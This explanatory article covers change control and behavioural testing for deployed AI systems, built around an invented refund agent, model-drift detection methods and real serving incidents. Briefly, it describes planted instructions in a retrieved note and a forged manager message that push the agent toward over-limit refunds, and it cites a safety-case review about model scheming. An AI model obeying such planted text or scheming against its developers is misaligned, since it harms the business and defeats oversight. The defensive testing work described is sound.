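# Change control and behavioural testing as assurance methods for deployed AI systems

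## What the two methods do and why each needs the other

Change control and behavioural testing are methods for justifying confidence in a deployed AI system. Behavioural testing means giving the system inputs and judging what it says or does, without relying on knowledge of its inner workings. Change control is an organisation's procedure for recording, assessing, approving and releasing changes to the system, and for reversing them if necessary. Because a test shows how one version of the system behaved, the organisation needs change control to establish whether that version is still in use.

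The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *assurance* as "grounds for justified confidence" that a security or privacy claim holds or will hold. The definition also works for other kinds of claims. A team can be confident, and even right, but it has no assurance to offer if it cannot show others the grounds for its confidence.

A *claim* is a checkable statement about the system. *Evidence* is anything that helps show whether a claim is true, such as test results, logs or a reading of the code. An *assurance case* is a structured argument that links claims to evidence; when the claims concern safety, people usually call it a safety case. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI that acts through robots, says the argument should also state its assumptions and name the changes and observations that should prompt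 a team to check again.

The *configuration* is everything that shapes the deployed system's behaviour, including the model, its instructions, the tools it can call and the filters on its output. The *baseline* is the configuration that the organisation last approved for use, and the team judges every proposed change against it. Published evaluations usually report on a model, but the decision to deploy concerns the whole configuration. This matters because a model that behaves well on its own can still do damage once somebody connects it to a tool that moves money. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for authorising AI systems that nobody has yet validated in practice, starts from this mismatch between evaluation and deployment.

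### An invented refund agent

Suppose an online shop runs an agent, meaning an AI system that can take actions as well as produce text. It answers customers' questions about refunds and can issue refunds itself. Its configuration has one language model and one prompt, the standing instructions that the shop's staff wrote. Before answering, the model reads passages from a store of policy documents. A refund tool lets it send an order number and an amount to the shop's payments server, where a few lines of code reject any refund above €200. The model cannot alter that code.

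The shop makes two claims about this agent:

- **The policy claim:** the agent misstates the refund policy in fewer than 2 of every 100 refund conversations.
- **The limit claim:** the server completes no refund above €200, whatever the model requests.

The policy claim is about the model's replies. It is stated as a rate because the wording of those replies varies and the shop can read only a sample of conversations. The limit claim is about what the server permits, so an engineer can read the code and also send over-limit requests to see whether any money moves. The agent's messages are poor evidence for the limit claim, since they might report a refund that the server blocked, or a refusal when the refund went through. *AgentEval* (2026), a proposal for assessing agents that alter records, opens with the same problem, in which a refund agent reports success and the assessor still has to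 find out whether money moved exactly once.

Srivastava works through a similar refund agent, also with made-up counts, and his numbers show how far the two kinds of claim can come apart. Instructions planted in a retrieved note lead his model to request an over-limit refund in 3 of 20 trials. His imaginary team then adds an independent check on the server. The planted note still gets the model to make the request, but none of 60 forced over-limit attempts completes. So the model misbehaves while the limit holds. (Sixty clean trials leave room for a failure rate of up to about 6%, which is one reason for the shop to have somebody read the code too.)

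The limit claim also covers less than it may seem to. Two refunds of €150 on the same order would not violate it, so if the shop cares about that case, it needs another claim.

### Where the methods come from

Change control is part of configuration management, the engineering discipline of knowing exactly which version of each part a product contains and controlling how the parts change. An engineer who has tested revision B of a brake valve has learned little about a vehicle fitted with revision C, unless someone has recorded how the two revisions differ. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) counts configuration management among the assurances about process and organisation that a safety case needs in addition to product tests. It cites aviation, car-making, nuclear power and medical devices as industries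 that never accept product testing alone.

Behavioural testing, also called black-box testing, comes from software engineering. The tester checks a system's outputs for given inputs and ignores its internal structure. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1995 work by Beizer for the idea and applies it to language processing with a method called CheckList. At the time, researchers mostly judged a language model by its accuracy on examples held out from training. CheckList added a grid with linguistic capabilities, such as negation, as rows and types of test as columns. Testers filled the cells with many simple cases, often from templates. For example, a template with slots for the negation, the verb and the noun can produce "I didn't love the food".

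Behavioural testing found faults in products already on sale. Google's commercial sentiment service, which rated text as positive, negative or neutral, failed 76.4% of one set of simple negation tests. In a user study, the team responsible for a commercial sentiment model found new bugs in it, although they had already tested it extensively and customers were using it. Those products are long out of date, but the approach has lasted, partly because it needs no access to training data or model structure, so customers can test someone else's model.

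In a footnote to the same paper, Ribeiro and colleagues report that they accessed the commercial services through paid interfaces in November 2019 and got similar results in April 2020. The repeat was worth mentioning because a provider can change such a service without changing the interface the customer sees, which is the difficulty that change control exists to handle.

### What a test result supports

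A test of a configuration *C* under conditions *O* can support a claim about *C* under *O*. These conditions include the kinds of request, the state of the customer accounts and the load on the servers. Months later the shop is running some configuration *C′* under conditions *O′*. To say that the claim still holds, it needs the further premise that the differences between *C* and *C′*, and between *O* and *O′*, do not matter to this claim.

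Testing alone cannot show that its results still apply, because a test report describes only the configuration tested, *C*, and not what the operator has installed since. Change control identifies the configuration now running, *C′*, and lists how it differs from *C*, so that someone can judge whether the differences matter. If that judgement is doubtful, the operator tests again. Without the original test there would be no results to carry forward, because change records show what is running but not how it behaves.

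Srivastava adds time to the list, so evidence supports a claim for the configuration, conditions and period in which the team produced it. *AgentEval* separates the history of a run, which is fixed, from whether anyone may rely on the run today. This seems the right way to think about old test results. In June, the March result is still a true record of the system tested in March, but how far it applies to the system now answering customers is an open question.

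Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. In an external review by Barrett and colleagues, six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months. One of their objections was that developers continuously update frontier models between major releases. Without assured change control and regression testing, they write, "safety evidence for version X provides no guarantee for version X+δ". Regression testing means running tests on the new version to catch behaviour that was acceptable in the old version and no longer is.

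DeepMind did set a boundary, as it meant the case to cover immediate successors within four months. The reviewers considered this informal because it had no measurable criterion. They also noted that scheming draws on planning and on modelling what other people believe, two abilities that developers work to improve because they make a product more useful. Each release may therefore weaken the claim that the earlier tests supported, so a team cannot treat the updates as random variation around a safe starting point.

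Results for one version give a team some evidence about a close successor, even if they offer "no guarantee". Barrett and colleagues were also reviewing a claim about severe harm, for which they want far stronger evidence than a shop needs for its refund conversations. Yang and colleagues want each change traced to the particular claims and tests it affects, so a team need not repeat every test after every edit. Srivastava proposes that changes invalidate evidence in proportion. But the argument from Barrett and colleagues does rule out assuming that an old result carries over until somebody shows that it doesn't.

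In conventional software, programmers can ensure that a small edit has no effect. A calculator gives the same answer to "17+25" with or without spaces because a programmer made it ignore the spaces. Nothing enforces this in a language model. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites experiments by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B changed by up to 76 percentage points when the format of the prompt changed and its meaning did not. That is the largest gap they reported, on one older model, so it is a poor guide to what a typical edit does, but it does show that the size of an edit doesn't reliably predict the size of its effect. A change log can record that somebody reformatted the prompt, but the operator has to test the agent to learn how its behaviour changed.

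### Three events that can end an assurance

Edits to the system are only one way for an assurance to lapse. The other ways are easiest to see in a formula that Zhao takes from software reliability. In the simplest case, where a fixed system always gives the same response to the same request, the probability of failure on the next request is

$$p = \sum_x P(x)\,J(x, f(x))$$

Here *x* is a possible request and *P(x)* is how often users send it. The system's response is *f(x)*, and *J* equals 1 if the judging procedure counts that response as a failure and 0 otherwise. The sum is the total frequency of requests that end in failure. A realistic calculation is more complicated, because a language model may answer the same request differently on different days and a conversation has many turns. It still depends on how the system responds, what people ask it and what counts as a failure, and a change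 in any of these can alter *p*.

When the model's provider issues a new version or a member of staff rewrites the prompt, *f* is no longer the function that the shop tested. For the refund agent, a new model weakens the evidence for the policy claim, but the limit claim still holds if the server code and the route to it have not changed.

The way people use a system can change even when nobody edits it. The shop might open in a second country, or at Christmas customers might start asking about returned gifts instead of late parcels. Zhao reports an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten users asked questions like those in the first set, the weighted average would be about 87%. If the mix were reversed, the same model with the same weights and prompt would average about 59%. A change log that tracks only files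 would not record this shift. Yang and colleagues warn that a claim about a deployed system can lapse without any obvious failure, and a change in what users ask is a good example.

A change in grading can alter the measured failure rate even when the agent stays the same. The shop might hire a stricter grader, for example, or replace human graders with a model. Swapping graders usually affects the scores, because human graders disagree with one another and models acting as graders can favour longer answers or answers resembling their own. Zhao therefore wants the scoring rules and the judge to have their own version numbers, separate from the service's.

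A single event can fall under two of these headings. If the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, staff must update both the policy documents, which are part of the configuration, and the answer key that graders use. If they update only the documents, graders will mark correct answers as failures. If they update only the key, the agent will misinform customers even though every file in its configuration still matches the baseline.

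Each kind of change also needs a different remedy. After a change to the system, the shop has to rerun the affected tests. After a change in use, it needs new test requests that resemble what customers now ask, because repeating the old ones would only confirm the old result. If only the standard has changed, the shop may not need to run the agent again, because it can regrade the transcripts from the last test under the new rule if it kept them.

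## Recording the configuration and checking that it is what runs

To find out whether its system has changed, an operator needs a written description of the system it approved, called the configuration record. The record lists each part of the configuration precisely enough for someone else to compare it with what is running months later. Every test report cites the record by number.

The table shows a record, with made-up values, that the invented shop might keep for its refund agent. Where the model's provider does not reveal a detail, the shop writes "not disclosed" so a later reader knows where a change could happen unseen.

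| Item | Entry in record 12, approved 3 March 2026 | How a change can alter behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model "halden-2-2026-01-20" from an outside provider | The weights hold what the model has learned, so new ones can alter any reply |
| Precision (bits per number) | Not disclosed | Coarser rounding shifts the odds of each word and can flip close choices |
| Serving code and hardware | Provider's European service; details not disclosed | A fault here can put wrong words into the replies of an unchanged model |
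| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.3; at most 600 tokens | A higher temperature makes unlikely wordings, and unlikely mistakes, more common |
| Reasoning effort | Low | The model does more or less working before it answers or calls a tool |
| System prompt | Version 14, fingerprint 9c1e | A reworded rule can lead the agent to promise or refuse something new |
| Tools | Refund tool, version 7 | A renamed field can lead the model to send the wrong amount |
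| Permissions | Agent may create refunds only; server code version 22 rejects any above €200 | Wider permissions can turn a bad request into a completed payment |
| Retrieved documents | Policy store of 2 March; four passages per question | The model may repeat an outdated or planted policy |
| Memory | Last 20 messages; nothing survives the conversation | The agent can lose an order number, or carry one customer's details to another |
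| Filters | Shop's card-number filter, version 2; provider's filters not disclosed | A filter can block a correct answer or let private data through |
| Router | Shop uses one model; provider's routing not disclosed | Similar requests can reach different models or servers |
| Fallback | Staff take over after 30 seconds without a reply | A substitute model would answer customers without having passed the tests |

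A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing even one character of the prompt will almost certainly change the code, so the shop can check whether two versions differ without reading them.

Small entries in such a record, such as the system prompt, can matter a great deal. Three times in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*). Grok's developers blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the other.

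The effects of an edit can also spread beyond its subject. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) trained Llama-3 8B further on computer code. Even after one pass of 42 training steps, they detected the change more often than not in the model's continuations of Wikipedia paragraphs.

Memory needs an entry for a statistical reason too. The simple failure formula that Zhao uses assumes that the system returns to the same starting state before each request. An agent that remembers earlier customers doesn't, so its testers must know what was in its memory when they began.

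### A score belongs to more than a model

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out. On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, published two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The main difference was the harness, the software that shows the model each state of the game and passes on its moves.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The headline scores differ in reasoning effort as well, since the lower one came from the "max" setting and the higher one from "high". The full results separate the two influences:

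| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At equal reasoning effort, the two harnesses differ by at least 36 percentage points. Reasoning effort makes a large difference in the Standard harness and hardly any in the other, so describing its effect requires naming the harness. The record therefore has to include the whole combination.

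OpenAI had found something similar with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI took these measurements itself and had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own later results are consistent with its finding.

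ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it gives every provider's model the same minimal interface. This makes it fairer for comparing models, but someone deploying Astra with OpenAI's memory features would learn more from the score obtained with those features. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness.

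The refund agent has the same kind of setting, which keeps only the last 20 messages. If the shop tests the agent only with single questions, it won't find out how the agent handles a customer who gives the order number in message 2 and asks for the money in message 30.

### Model names and what a customer cannot see

A *dated identifier* is a model name that points to one fixed version, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". An *alias* is a name that the provider may point to a new version, so a customer who uses one cannot choose when updates happen. A dated identifier is better for a system that relies on test results, because the customer can test a new version before moving to it.

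A dated identifier only postpones the change, because providers retire old models. In January 2024 OpenAI withdrew four of its GPT-3 models and named gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as their replacement (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025, *You've Changed*). The shop should record any announced retirement date and plan tests of a successor before then.

A provider may also keep a versioned name in use after replacing the model behind it. The hosting company Together AI announced in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512 on 29 January 2026. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, give this as an example of a change that their monitoring detected from outside. A customer who relied on the "v0.3" in the name and did not read the changelog would have gone on citing tests of a model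 they were no longer using.

Customers of a hosted model cannot see much of its configuration, even when the provider names the model truthfully. Gao and colleagues found that only two of nine companies offering Llama models in 2024 disclosed optimisations that alter the output. Fireworks AI mentioned reusing stored answers for similar requests, and Together AI mentioned reduced precision. Outside auditors are also limited. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) reports that many of their techniques need access to a model's internal activations or a trace of its computation, which hosted services do not offer.

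### Why identical requests can get different answers

A language model can answer the same request differently without any change in its configuration, so sending a request twice and comparing the answers does not show whether the configuration has changed.

Most of the variation is deliberate. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every possible token *i*, and the serving software draws one at random with probability

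$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *T* is the temperature. Suppose that only two tokens are in play and their scores are 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the software picks the higher-scoring token 73% of the time, and at 0.5 it does so 88% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero it picks that token every time.

Even at temperature zero the answers can vary, because the scores vary slightly. A server processes requests from several customers together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. A different batch size can change the order in which the processor adds long lists of numbers, and the order affects the rounding. For example, if every result is rounded to three digits, adding 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right gives 100, but adding the two small numbers first gives 101.

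Differences this small change the output only when two tokens are almost equally probable, but one different token may change the rest of the reply. Successive requests may also run on different processors. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks and found that the probabilities of the next tokens fluctuated around stable averages. They cite work by He and the company Thinking Machines Lab, who traced the variation on a single processor to batch size and proposed software that removes it, but a customer can't install that software on a provider's servers.

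To check for change, then, the operator has to compare collections of answers. Repeated sampling matters for behavioural tests for the same reason.

### Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025

In the late summer of 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems degraded the replies of its Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes all of them to infrastructure, so a record of the model's name alone would have matched the running system throughout. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of processor and sells it through its own interface and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, and the faults affected these processors and channels unequally.

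On 5 August a router began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which engineers had set up for an upcoming context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how traffic was spread across the servers, which unintentionally increased the misrouting, and in the worst hour of 31 August it affected 16% of requests.

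Misrouting affected some users and platforms more than others. The routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's follow-ups were likely to go there too. About 30% of people who used the programming tool Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. The share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and gave 18 September as the date for completing the rollout on every platform.

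The corrupted output came from a faulty setting that Anthropic installed on 25 August on servers with Google's TPU processors. A speed optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. An answer to a question in English might include a Thai word, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

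The compiler fault dated back to at least December 2024, when engineers found that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. They added a workaround and later traced the problem to mismatched numerical precision. The model computed probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the processor, moved some operations to 32 bits. As a result, operations that should have identified the same token as most probable sometimes identified different ones.

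In late August 2025 the engineers deployed a rewrite that dealt with this mismatch, and they removed the workaround, which they believed was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been masking a fault in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

Anthropic confirmed that the compiler fault affected Haiku 3.5 and believed that it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3, though engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the behaviour. Anthropic reversed the deployment and changed to an exact method. A configuration record should therefore state what each workaround is for and treat its removal as a separate change, even when the removal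 is part of a repair.

Anthropic was already running benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and it released changes to small groups first. The evaluations were noisy, and they missed the damage users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and so may still finish a test task. The symptoms differed between platforms, which made the complaints look like random variation, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints surged on 29 August, nobody at first connected them with that day's routine change in traffic.

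Anthropic has since said that it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. This matters particularly for misrouting, because a tester who sends requests straight to a correctly configured server can't discover that customers are reaching another one. A low rate of misrouting is hard to detect even on the customers' route. Someone who could recognise every misrouted reply would need 373 independent requests for a 95% chance of seeing one if 0.8% of requests were misrouted, but only 18 if 16% were. Those requests would have to come from separate sessions because of the sticky routing.

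### Checking the running system against the record

The shop can do some of this checking with certainty and some only statistically. A workable routine has six steps:

1. **Compare the parts that the shop controls.** A program computes fingerprints of the live prompt, tool definitions, policy documents and payments-server code, and compares them with the record.
2. **Log the route of every request.** The log notes the model name that the provider returned, the prompt version, any filter that acted and whether the fallback took over. If the record says that one model handles everything and the log shows two, the shop has found a discrepancy without any statistics.
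3. **Save reference answers.** On the day of the approval test, staff send a fixed set of prompts many times each and store all the answers with the settings they used.
4. **Repeat the fixed prompts.** They do so on a schedule, with the same settings, through the route that customers use and in fresh sessions.
5. **Test whether the new answers differ from the reference answers** by more than chance would explain.
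6. **Investigate an alarm.** Staff repeat the comparison, read the provider's changelog, ask the provider and run the behavioural tests again.

Only the provider can log what happens inside its own service. Anthropic could probably have caught its misrouting early by counting short requests that arrived at the long-context servers, but its customers had no such log. Customers depend on the comparison in step 5 (a two-sample test) to check the part of the route they can't see.

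Gao and colleagues designed one for this purpose. Let *A* be the reference answers and *B* the new ones, and let $\bar{k}(A,B)$ be the average number of positions at which an answer from *A* and an answer from *B* to the same prompt have the same token. The test computes

$$D = \bar{k}(A,A) + \bar{k}(B,B) - 2\,\bar{k}(A,B)$$

leaving out comparisons of an answer with itself. If nothing has changed, answers agree across the two collections about as often as within them, and *D* is near zero. To judge whether a given *D* is large, a program can shuffle all the answers into two new groups at random, compute *D* again, and repeat this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the real one, the test raises an alarm. The 5% is also its false-alarm rate, so a shop that ran it daily on an unchanged service would get about 18 false alarms a year.

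In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts that each asked for the continuation of a Wikipedia passage. They collected an average of ten answers per prompt, with at most 50 tokens per answer. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected reduced precision and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical mark to the text, with a median power of 77.4% (power is the share of real changes that raise an alarm). It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit versions of a model. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, the test detected every swap between model families and about three quarters of the swaps within the Llama family.

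They then audited 31 commercial services for Llama models in the summer of 2024, using a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%, and the test flagged 11. Chance alone would account for well under one flag. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose services all passed, and the paper discloses this. A flag means the service's answers are different from those of the published weights, though not necessarily worse. On a set of programming tasks, the statistical distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

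*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later found the test less dependable. The test's power to detect reduced precision in smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate. The distance between two instances of the same model could also be large, even at a reputable provider. A team that wants to use the test should first run it on several pairs of samples taken on the same day, to learn how often it raises an alarm when nothing has changed.

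### Cheaper tests and smaller changes

The fear that hosted models change unnoticed became widespread in 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared two releases each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, several months apart. According to Dima and colleagues' summary, performance had improved on some tasks and worsened on others. The releases were openly different versions, so the comparison did not reveal a secret update. Critics also objected that some of the measured drift was a change of format. For example, if a newer version puts formatting marks around its code, the code can fail a check of whether it runs as it stands, even though the program itself is sound.

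Dima and colleagues compare models by simple features of their writing, such as length and sentiment, without scoring tasks. They had five OpenAI models each write 22,000 fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, then compared the collections with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. When the feature was how predictable each text was to the older model GPT-2, the test separated all four pairs of successive models and raised no false alarm in five comparisons of a model with itself. Five comparisons are too few to establish the false-alarm rate, since a test with a 5% rate would raise no false alarm in five comparisons 77% of the time.

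They also blended the output of two models to see how small a shift they could detect. With 11,000 texts in each collection, word count alone distinguished 97% of pairs whose blends differed by three percentage points, but none that differed by two. With 22,000 texts, it distinguished 84% at two points and none at one. Such a test would miss a fault that affected 0.8% of requests but should detect one that affected 16%, provided that the wrong server altered replies as much as swapping one of those models for the other did.

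In another experiment, the researchers added a line to the system prompt of Llama 3 70B telling the model to ignore the statement that it was the saddest model ever. The individual book reviews looked ordinary, but the average sentiment across 3,000 of them fell from 0.58 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1. Replacing "saddest" with "happiest" also lowered the average, to 0.48.

Buying thousands of texts for a daily check is expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues needed far less text because they used log probabilities, the scores from which a token is chosen, which some services return on request. They sent the letter "x", asked for one token and compared the average scores over time. On small altered models, this separated changed from unchanged versions with an AUC of 0.915. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a changed case a higher score than an unchanged one, and guessing gives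 0.5. The test from Gao and colleagues reached 0.670, and a short algebra benchmark reached 0.878. The margins of error of the new method and the benchmark overlap, so the clear advantage is cost. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with the new method, $146 with the Gao test and $332 with the benchmark.

The researchers monitored 189 services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. Nobody could confirm most of these, so the researchers set a very high threshold, 12 standard deviations above a service's usual variation. They saw no change in 19 OpenAI services, which suggests that some providers keep versions stable. The method needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the services they could reach through the gateway OpenRouter returned. It might also miss a change that only made replies shorter, because the first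 token might stay the same.

The 2026 successor to this method, by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, needs only the visible text. It uses *border inputs*, which are prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely output. At temperature zero, the service sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other. Almost any small change to the model breaks the tie, so the service then returns only one of them. On altered models, sampling three answers to each of five prompts gave an AUC of 0.9, and running this check hourly costs about $2.20 a year. The Gao test reached an AUC of 0.61 at the same cost.

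A single check is weak evidence of a change, because even when the tie is unbroken, three draws are identical a quarter of the time. In a trial on 53 commercial services over 23 days, the researchers therefore counted a change only if the new pattern lasted at least four days. They found eight changes, including the Mistral replacement that Together AI had announced. In a search of 131 services, they found border inputs on 73% to 78%, depending on how much they were willing to spend, so some customers will need another method.

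A customer should also decide which changes should trigger an alarm. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test designed to detect a different underlying model, so it deliberately ignores small changes to the temperature. The test could detect a 4-bit model served in place of a 16-bit one, but only with a suitable prompt. One prompt revealed the swap in 42% of queries and another in 6%, barely above the false-alarm rate of about 5%. *CertClaim* (2026) criticises other tests for comparing a service with one reference configuration and so treating an honest provider's deployment change as a substitution. Such an alarm is still useful for change control, because an honest change can affect the customer's evidence as much as a dishonest one.

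Providers could settle more of these questions than customers can. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking a small fraction of requests with cryptographic proofs that the promised computation took place, and reports that this reduces throughput by less than 1%. But methods based on proofs generally need the provider's cooperation, and when Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues asked four companies about suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. A customer in that position knows that something has changed but not what, and has to test the agent again to learn whether it still answers questions about refunds correctly.

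## Testing one configuration

The shop follows the same steps to test the refund agent before launch and after discovering that its hosted model has changed. Staff turn each claim into a pass rule, choose the cases and decide how many they need. They then run the recorded configuration, grade the results, work out how far chance could have affected those results and write down what the results cover.

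### From a claim to a pass rule

The policy claim allows fewer than 2 misstatements in every 100 refund conversations, but two people could easily count differently, so the shop first has to say where a conversation ends. In Zhao's example of a billing assistant, a conversation runs from a new request until an answer, a handover to staff, the customer's departure or a preset limit on length. The assessor decides in advance how to score each ending. The score for handovers matters a lot because an agent that passed every customer to staff would never misstate the policy.

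Suppose the shop decides that a conversation fails if any message gives a refund period, amount or condition that contradicts the policy documents in record 12. A handover does not count as a failure, but the shop sets a separate limit on how many it will accept.

The rule also has to allow for chance in the test results. Zhao suggests accepting a system only if the *upper confidence bound* on its failure rate is below the limit. If the test were repeated many times, a one-sided 95% upper bound would be at or above the true failure rate at least 95% of the time. In his made-up example, the limit is 2.5%, the observed failure rate is 1.8% and the bound is 2.9%, so the assessor does not accept the system. Its true rate may well be under 2.5%, but the test was too small to show it.

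The limit claim needs a stricter rule. A single completed refund of €201 refutes it, however many other attempts the server blocked.

Staff should write down both rules before the first run. Once they have seen the results, they can too easily find a reason to discount an awkward failure.

### Choosing the cases

Zhao distinguishes *debug testing*, which looks for faults to fix, from *acceptance testing*, which estimates how the system will perform in use. Debug testers pick hard and suspicious cases, while acceptance testers want cases that match the *operational profile*, the mix of users, inputs and conditions in actual use.

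The number of faults found in testing is a poor guide to how often users will hit one. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

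For acceptance, the shop could draw refund conversations at random from last month's logs and remove the personal details. If it wants more examples of a rare request, it can include extra ones and correct for this afterwards. Say that gift returns make up 2% of real conversations but 20% of the test, and that the agent fails 5% of gift cases and 1% of the rest. The raw failure rate in the test is 1.8%. Weighting each group by its real share gives

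$$0.02 \times 5\% + 0.98 \times 1\% = 1.08\%$$

When staff are looking for faults, a list of risks helps them think beyond the requests they already know. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) uses six categories: factual errors and omissions, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability when something changes, and adversarial misuse. Out-of-scope advice is easy to overlook because it can be correct. For example, a customer might ask the refund agent whether to sue the manufacturer, and the shop would not want the agent to answer even if its answer would be correct.

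The shop should keep the acceptance cases away from whoever edits the prompt. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, point out that a sealed set of cases stops being independent once its results guide revisions. A prompt that staff have adjusted until it passes 200 test conversations may do worse on new ones.

### Five kinds of test

A **fixed case** has a known answer. The tester writes, "My coat arrived 31 days ago. Can I send it back?" The policy allows 30 days, so the agent should say no. Such cases are easy to grade and repeat, but they cover only the situations somebody thought of.

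In an **invariance test**, the tester changes the wording of a question and checks that the decision stays the same. The tester might send the coat question again in lower case, with a spelling mistake or with an angry opening line. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer, because if the agent says no to one version and yes to another, at least one reply is wrong. However, an agent that gives the same wrong answer every time will pass. Replies also vary by chance, so the tester should send each version several times before concluding that the wording caused a difference.

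The new wording must also preserve the request. Replacing "coat" with "swimsuit" in a question about returns could change the correct answer, because the shop may refuse to take back swimwear. Zhao warns that two texts do not necessarily call for the same answer just because a program rates them as similar.

An **adversarial test** uses input designed to make the agent misbehave. For example, a customer pastes in a message, supposedly from the shop's manager, that approves a €450 refund. Failure rates from ordinary conversations can't predict how often such attacks succeed, because attackers adapt their messages to the defences they meet. Zhao therefore wants security claims to rest on adversarial evaluation and worst-case reasoning. Zhou adds that ordinary customers sometimes write messages that happen to resemble attacks, so the tests should include a real customer quoting a real manager.

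**Multi-turn tests** catch mistakes that depend on what was said earlier in the conversation. For example, a customer might ask about a lamp, then about a chair, then write "all right, refund it". The agent has to work out which item "it" means, or ask. A fixed script works only while the agent responds roughly as the script's author expected, so the shop needs a person or another model to play the customer in longer conversations.

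Because the agent can move money, the shop also needs **inspection of its actions**. Suppose the agent tells a customer that it has refunded €80. The tester checks the payments records for exactly one refund, of the right amount on the right order, and looks for any other record that changed. The tester also needs to check the steps before the refund. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, note that an agent can reach a correct final answer by an incorrect route. For example, the refund agent might approve a return for a coat without looking up the delivery date. If the coat happened to arrive last week, the decision is correct, but skipping the same step could lead to a wrong decision for the next customer. Badagi and colleagues also note that a correct reply does not confirm that the system retrieved the right document.

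### Deriving tests from the prompt

Staff can generate some of these cases from the prompt itself. Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues (2025), in *PromptPex*, describe a tool that does this with a series of requests to language models:

1. A model reads the prompt and writes an *input specification*, which describes what counts as valid input.
2. It extracts *output rules*, each of which a checker can apply to an output without seeing the input.
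3. It writes an *inverse rule* for each one, describing an output that would break it.
4. It writes test inputs from the rules and the inverse rules, keeping within the input specification.
5. The tool runs the tests on one or more models, and a separate model judges whether each output complies with the prompt.

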